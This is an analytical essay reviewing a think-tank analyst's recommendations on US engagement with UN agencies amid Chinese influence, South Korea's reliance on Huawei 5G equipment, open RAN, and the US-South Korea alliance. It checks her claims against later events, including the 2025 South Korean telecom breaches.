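4. Use global events to push back. Examine whether Trump could legally leave the WHO on his own authority, limit a president's power to leave or defund such agencies, and press for the truth about the origins of COVID-19. Lee also wanted more money for regional bodies such as the Asian Development Bank.

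The central recommendation was that the United States stay in UN bodies. Lee argued that leaving them gives China room to take over. She cited a Center for American Progress study that found some Chinese scholars also arguing that American withdrawals had created demand for China to fill the gap. Her own example was UNESCO, where the United States cut off $80 million a year in 2011, about 22 percent of the budget, and China pledged millions for education programmes.

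Lee was wrong to say, in her example from the pandemic, that China had responded to the American break with the WHO by promising the UN more than $2 billion. Xi Jinping had promised $2 billion to help countries affected by the pandemic, especially developing ones. In the week after Trump halted American funding for the WHO, China offered $30 million, according to ChinaFile's *How Will China Shape Global Governance*. The United States had been giving the WHO several hundred million dollars a year.

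Two commissioners argued against her. James Talent, a former Republican senator, objected to any law that stopped a president from cutting funds. He said American money gave Washington influence at the WHO, but "if they know we can't reduce it, poof, the leverage goes away". Lee agreed that the threat was useful and did not defend such a law. She replied that Trump had given the WHO too little time to reform in the middle of a pandemic, and that China was ready to step in.

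China's later conduct gives Talent's argument some support. The House committee reports that late Chinese payments in 2023 contributed to a hiring freeze that stalled UN human rights investigations, and that observers thought the delay was deliberate. So withholding money can work, but only a member can do it, as China did, because a country that has left has no more dues to withhold.

Robin Cleveland, who chaired the commission, asked what the United States got for the roughly $10 billion it spent each year and whether the money might do more in regional partnerships. Lee answered that China used agencies that seemed unimportant to sign Belt and Road agreements and promote its technology companies. She mentioned a data-sharing platform that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had set up with the UN Development Programme. Her answer covered what China gained, but she did not estimate the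 American return.

Both sides may also have overrated China's success. *Mixed report card*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that China was still selective in its approach to the UN and that its efforts did not necessarily bring influence. The record on senior posts fits this view. Lee expected the promotion of Chinese nationals to bring greater benefits, and in 2020 they led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies. Good Authority's *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* reported that China was then campaigning for a fifth, the World Intellectual Property Organization, but Singapore's candidate won. By 2025 Qu was the only head of a specialised agency on the House committee's list of Chinese officials.

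The committee's staffing figures also look less dramatic beside the growth of the UN's total workforce. Between 2005 and 2023, the number of Chinese nationals working for the UN grew by 187 percent, but the total workforce grew by 131 percent, so China's share rose by only about a quarter. Lee herself had listed weaknesses in China's position, including slogans that most countries found hollow.

The United States followed her main advice for four years and then abandoned it. Joe Biden cancelled the WHO withdrawal when he took office in 2021, and the country rejoined the Human Rights Council in 2022 and UNESCO in 2023. Trump withdrew the country from the council again in February 2025. The WHO withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and the UNESCO withdrawal is due to take effect at the end of 2026. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, about half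 of them UN bodies. DESA was on the list, so the United States has left or is leaving three of the seven parts of the UN that Lee and Sullivan studied, though it remains in the ITU.

The House committee, which has a Republican majority, praised Trump's "tough love" towards the UN in its March 2026 report. But it also took two positions close to Lee's. It wanted stronger American leadership in the UN's standard-setting bodies, and suggested that the US pay some of its overdue contributions to gain influence.

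China has partly filled the gap left by the United States. In May 2025, four months after Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, China promised the agency $500 million over five years. This is much more than it offered in 2020, but it replaces only a fraction of the American funding.

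## South Korea, Huawei and the alliance with the United States

In addition to her work on who writes telecommunications rules at the ITU, Lee studied who builds the networks. *Digital Entanglement* (CNAS, 2020), which she wrote with Martijn Rasser, Joshua Fitt and Coby Goldberg, examines this question through the case of South Korea. In April 2019, South Korea became the first country to launch commercial 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks.

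They used "digital entanglement" to mean a country's dependence on Chinese digital equipment, customers and investment, which makes it hard to change course. They thought South Korea had become dependent in this way without ever deciding to.

### How South Korea became entangled

LG Uplus, the smallest of South Korea's three main mobile carriers, had long trailed SK Telecom and KT. In 2013 it chose Huawei as one of the suppliers for its 4G network, reportedly at prices up to 30 percent below those of rival suppliers. Lee and her co-authors attributed the figure to South Korean "foreign policy insiders", but the only interview cited in their notes on this passage is with Choi Byungil. The figure may therefore rest on one person's recollection seven years later.

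They also wrote that President Lee Myung-bak left the decision to the private sector. He left office in February 2013, so for most of that year any objection would have had to come from his successor, Park Geun-hye. In 2014, after talks between Washington and Seoul, LG Uplus agreed to keep Huawei's 4G equipment away from American military bases.

The 4G contract made Huawei the easy choice for 5G. LG Uplus, like many carriers, connected its new 5G radios to its existing 4G core, the central computers that set up each connection. A carrier that changed supplier had to make one company's new radios work with another's old equipment, or pay to replace both. Lee and her co-authors had no estimate of what this would cost LG Uplus, so they used British figures, which suggested hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

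Huawei also bought about $11 billion of South Korean products in 2019 for its phones and network equipment, so its suppliers had a reason to argue against a ban. But new American export controls had cut off much of this trade by the time the report appeared. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two big memory-chip makers, had been earning more than $8 billion a year from Huawei, and in September 2020, a month before publication, both said they would stop supplying it because of the controls. Lee and her co-authors noted the lost sales but did not consider whether they made a ban easier.

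Fear of China was harder to remove. In July 2016 Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, and in 2017 China retaliated. The number of Chinese visitors, who had been half of all tourists in South Korea, fell by more than 60 percent. The Chinese government shut South Korean shops in China, which badly hurt the Lotte conglomerate, and Chinese consumers boycotted Korean cars. By 2018 South Korea was selling China more than $160 billion of goods a year, and its government did not want China to retaliate again.

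In January 2018 the science minister, You Young-min, suggested that carriers should buy 5G equipment made in South Korea. By July he was saying that Huawei's security "should not be discussed because China is sensitive to it". President Moon Jae-in's government left the choice to the carriers and kept to this position despite American pressure. You's successor told the National Assembly in July 2020 that LG Uplus would judge for itself, as Cho reported in *Minister of Science and ICT*.

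Moon also wanted China's help with North Korea. Lee and her co-authors expected Xi Jinping to lobby for Huawei at a summit with Moon in the autumn of 2020, but the summit never took place.

All this explains the government's caution better than it explains LG Uplus's choice of Huawei. SK Telecom and KT also had to deal with China and a hands-off government, but neither bought Huawei's 5G equipment. LG Uplus, which had about a quarter of the country's 5G customers, bought it, and the discount and the 4G contract are enough to explain why.

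### Core and edge

A mobile network has a core, which identifies customers and directs their calls and data, and an edge, the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. In 4G the sensitive functions sit mostly in the core, so a carrier can buy antennas from a supplier it doesn't trust and keep that supplier out of the rest of the network. 5G gets some of its speed by moving computing towards the edge, closer to the user. Lee and her co-authors concluded that a 5G carrier could no longer cleanly separate the sensitive parts of its network from an untrusted supplier.

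They worried that Chinese spies could use a hidden way in, or "backdoor", and also that North Korean hackers could exploit flaws that Huawei had failed to fix. Huawei might also have to delay repairs during a political dispute, which would be serious once water supplies and power grids depended on 5G.

Seoul replied that Huawei supplied less than 10 percent of the country's 5G hardware and that the equipment was isolated from defence and security networks. The first claim looks about right. In November 2020 the finance chief of LG Uplus said that Huawei accounted for about 30 percent of the company's 5G coverage, according to Koo's *LGU+ "No Issues with Huawei... 2G Service to Be Discontinued Next Year"*. LG Uplus had a quarter of the country's customers, so that comes to 7 or 8 percent of the national total, though this is only a rough check because coverage and hardware are different measures.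 The finance chief also said the company had stocked the parts it needed for maintenance, which reduces the danger from delayed repairs, at least for a while. Seoul's second claim covers only part of the problem, since isolating defence networks does not protect hospitals or power companies.

The main evidence for the core-and-edge argument came from Britain, which let Huawei into the edge of its 5G networks in January 2020 and banned it in July. Lee and her co-authors attributed the reversal to a government audit that found Huawei incapable of fixing its many software flaws. But the audit report in their notes is from March 2019, ten months before Britain let Huawei in, which doesn't fit that explanation.

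American policy changed in between. On 15 May 2020 Washington announced that it would restrict Huawei's ability to design and make chips with US technology. CSIS's *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma* treated this as the event that overturned the British precedent Seoul had been watching. Britain's cyber security agency feared that Huawei would switch to substitute chips that the agency could not properly check. The British ban is good evidence that sanctions had made Huawei a riskier supplier, but it doesn't show that Britain had found the core and the edge of a 5G network inseparable.

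The blurring has also been slow in South Korea. At the end of 2025, LG Uplus and SK Telecom were still running their 5G radios from a 4G core, according to Fierce Network's *South Korea mandates 5G SA upgrades for operators*. This should have left much of the old boundary in place. The government has made "standalone" 5G, which has its own core, compulsory in 2026, and in July LG Uplus was planning to have it by the end of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily. The warning may therefore matter more now than it did in the six years after Lee and her co-authors gave it.

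### Eight recommendations

In July 2020 a State Department official, Robert Strayer, urged LG Uplus to drop Huawei and added that the United States would offer no incentives for doing so (Baek, in *US State Department Urges Replacement of Huawei Equipment, Mentions LGU+*). Lee and her co-authors thought this approach was failing. "Talk is cheap but unwinding digital entanglement with China is not," they wrote. They addressed eight recommendations to the US government, two under each of four principles:

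1. Use evidence about security risks. Share more intelligence on 5G and its supply chains with Seoul, and explain the risks to the South Korean public through universities and the local press.
2. Create affordable alternatives to Huawei. Help Samsung and other suppliers win business, and invest in open RAN.
3. Make allies harder to coerce. Help Seoul weigh geopolitical risk before it approves technology deals, as it already does in energy policy, and organise a joint response to Chinese economic pressure.
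4. Offer cooperation on technology. Work with several allies on cyber security, research and digital infrastructure for poorer countries, and create a new group of democracies to coordinate technology policy.

The second principle is the most relevant to the original problem, because LG Uplus had chosen its equipment based on price. RAN stands for radio access network, the antennas and base stations at the edge of a mobile network. Carriers traditionally buy the radio and the computer that processes its signals from the same company, because each manufacturer connects the two in its own proprietary way. Open RAN uses published specifications for these connections, so a carrier can combine one company's radios with another's software and replace either later. Smaller companies can then sell a single part without building a whole network.

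Lee and her co-authors wanted Washington to support this with research money, government purchases and tax incentives for testing whether different makers' parts worked together. They hoped it would produce a cheaper alternative to Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, and thought commercial deployments had already shown it was viable for 5G.

Open RAN has moved slowly in South Korea. In December 2024 LG Uplus announced an open RAN network on one university campus in the city of Gumi, built under a government programme with Nokia and Samji Electronics, a Korean firm (LG's *금오공대 캠퍼스에 오픈랜 상용망 구축* (2024)). Nokia is one of the companies whose dominance open RAN was supposed to reduce. The network connected to LG Uplus's commercial core and gave customers on campus service as good as ordinary 5G. The following October LG Uplus was extending the test to the rest of the campus, according to The Asia Business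 Daily's *LG Uplus Expands Open RAN Demonstration Complex*. So the technology works, but five years after the report LG Uplus was still testing it on a university campus.

The other unusual proposal was a counter-coercion fund. The United States and its allies, including South Korea, would agree on what counts as Chinese economic coercion, pool money and compensate those who lost business because of it. American and Japanese scholars had already suggested versions of this. If the fund worked, China would gain less from each threat because the target could afford to resist.

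The THAAD dispute shows how hard it would be to decide which losses to attribute to Beijing. Losses from a government order to close a shop are easy to classify, but when Chinese consumers stop buying Korean cars, someone has to decide how much of the loss was Beijing's doing and how much was due to public anger or better Chinese cars. Lee and her co-authors did not suggest a size for the fund or say how much each country would pay, the questions allies would be most likely to disagree about. In 2023 the G7, which does not include South Korea, set up a platform to coordinate responses to economic coercion, but it was not a compensation fund.

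### LG Uplus and the breaches of 2025

In December 2023, LG Uplus was still the only South Korean carrier using Huawei's 5G equipment, and it indicated that it would not cut ties (The Korea Times' *China's Huawei calls LG Uplus important global client* (2023)). Financial News (2026) estimated Huawei's 2024 sales to LG Uplus at 86.1 billion won (roughly $60 million) and described LG Uplus as probably Huawei's only major customer in the country. Lee and her co-authors were right that the relationship would be hard to end. But the other carriers did not follow LG Uplus, and many in the industry now expect Huawei to lose out in the South Korean market.

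The worst known breach of a South Korean carrier in these years was at SK Telecom, which had rejected Huawei for 5G. In April 2025 hackers took SIM-card data belonging to about 25 million of its subscribers. Investigators found that the intruders had first planted malware there in June 2022, according to Moon (2025) in *Who hacked South Korea's largest telecom, and why?*. The American military command in the country, USFK, advised its personnel on protecting their phones and bank accounts.

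Most of the malware was BPFDoor, which gives an intruder a hidden way into Linux servers. Trend Micro, a security firm, calls it a state-sponsored espionage tool and connects it with Red Menshen, a group that researchers generally believe to be Chinese. Its use doesn't prove who attacked SK Telecom, because the code leaked in 2022 and anyone could then adapt it (The Korea Times, 2025). If the attackers were Chinese, they got into the country's largest carrier without needing Huawei's 5G equipment.

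Weak security around KT's femtocells, small base stations that improve indoor coverage, let an illegal device connect to the company's internal network. Thieves obtained data on 22,227 subscribers and made 777 unauthorised payments, according to MLex's *South Korea faults KT in femtocell breach probe* (2025). The case gives Lee and her co-authors some support, because it shows how a device at the edge of a network can give access to the rest of it. But the fault lay in how KT checked the devices that connected to its network.

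LG Uplus is potentially the most interesting case, but also the least clear. The company at first denied being hacked, then agreed in October 2025 to report a suspected breach (The Korea Times' *LG Uplus agrees to report suspected cyber breach* (2025)). The suspected breach involved a system for managing passwords. Edaily reported in July 2026 that South Korea's privacy commission had found that LG Uplus reinstalled the software on the relevant servers and threw away some of the servers, which made it very difficult to establish what had happened.

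These cases suggest that replacing Huawei would have left the larger weaknesses in place. They don't show that Huawei is safe, since a carrier that misses an intruder for almost three years would probably also miss a hostile supplier. Lee and her co-authors had already described South Korea's traditionally lax approach to data privacy, including a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that eBay's Korean business owed no compensation after hackers took the details of about 10 million people. But none of their eight recommendations dealt with how carriers protected their own servers.

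### A wider alliance

Lee, Fitt and Goldberg published a second report, CNAS's *Renew, Elevate, Modernize* (2020), on 16 November, just after Joe Biden won the presidential election. It proposed a plan for the whole alliance and had a foreword by Mark Lippert, the US ambassador in Seoul from 2014 to 2017. The alliance dates from the aftermath of the Korean War, and the United States still keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (2026).

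The three authors repeated Lee's argument of January 2019 that concentrating almost entirely on North Korea had made the alliance unstable. They wanted the two countries to cooperate on renewable energy, space, smart cities and secure telecommunications, and to invest together in unmanned weapons and other military technology. In diplomacy, they wanted the allies to work together against foreign influence operations and on rules for cyberspace. They also wanted the United States to work behind the scenes to calm disputes between South Korea and Japan.

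On trade, they proposed that both countries join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. This was the least realistic proposal, because Trump had pulled the United States out of the agreement's predecessor in 2017 and Biden did not try to join.

Much of the rest has become ordinary policy. Biden brought the leaders of South Korea and Japan together at Camp David in 2023. By February 2026 the alliance's agenda was expanding to include advanced technology, supply chains, energy and deterring China, according to Haggard (2026). The technology part took longer, and *Building a New U.S.-Korea Technology Alliance* (Chung Min Lee, 2024) still described a durable technology alliance as something the two countries needed to build.

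How much the blueprint contributed is unclear. Ely Ratner, whom the authors thanked for his help, ran Indo-Pacific policy at the Pentagon under Biden, so their ideas could have reached the government through him. But Trump's second administration has its own programme of "alliance modernization". Seol's *The Path Forward for Alliance Modernization and Redesigning the U.S.-South Korea Alliance* calls it the defining framework for restructuring the alliance. Administrations with very different views of allies have wanted South Korea to do more, and they probably would have wanted this without a think tank's suggestion.

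### Between pressure and negotiation

The blueprint criticised Washington's "halting and inconsistent approach to Pyongyang" and called for a "more complementary division of labor" between the allies, to stop North Korea from exploiting differences between their priorities. Presumably, Seoul would do more of the work on reconciliation while Washington handled the nuclear talks and most of the sanctions, and each would keep the other informed.

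Lee had by then been writing about North Korea for almost two years, including for 38 North, a website that specialises in the country. In December 2019 she, Kliman and Fitt published *Crossed Wires*, a CNAS report subtitled "Recalibrating Engagement with North Korea for an Era of Competition with China". Ten months later, in *Digital Entanglement*, she and her co-authors also linked North Korea to competition with China, arguing that China's influence over Pyongyang made it harder for Seoul to reject Huawei.

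Lee favoured negotiation, with pressure held in reserve. The partial deal she and Cronin had recommended in February 2019 was closer to Seoul's position than official American policy was, but its conditions kept some pressure on Pyongyang. The division of labour fits this approach, since it lets the allies offer talks and apply pressure at the same time.

It also depends on North Korea wanting something from Seoul. At the end of 2023 Kim Jong Un abandoned reunification as a goal and began treating the South as a hostile foreign state, so Seoul could do very little of its half of the work.
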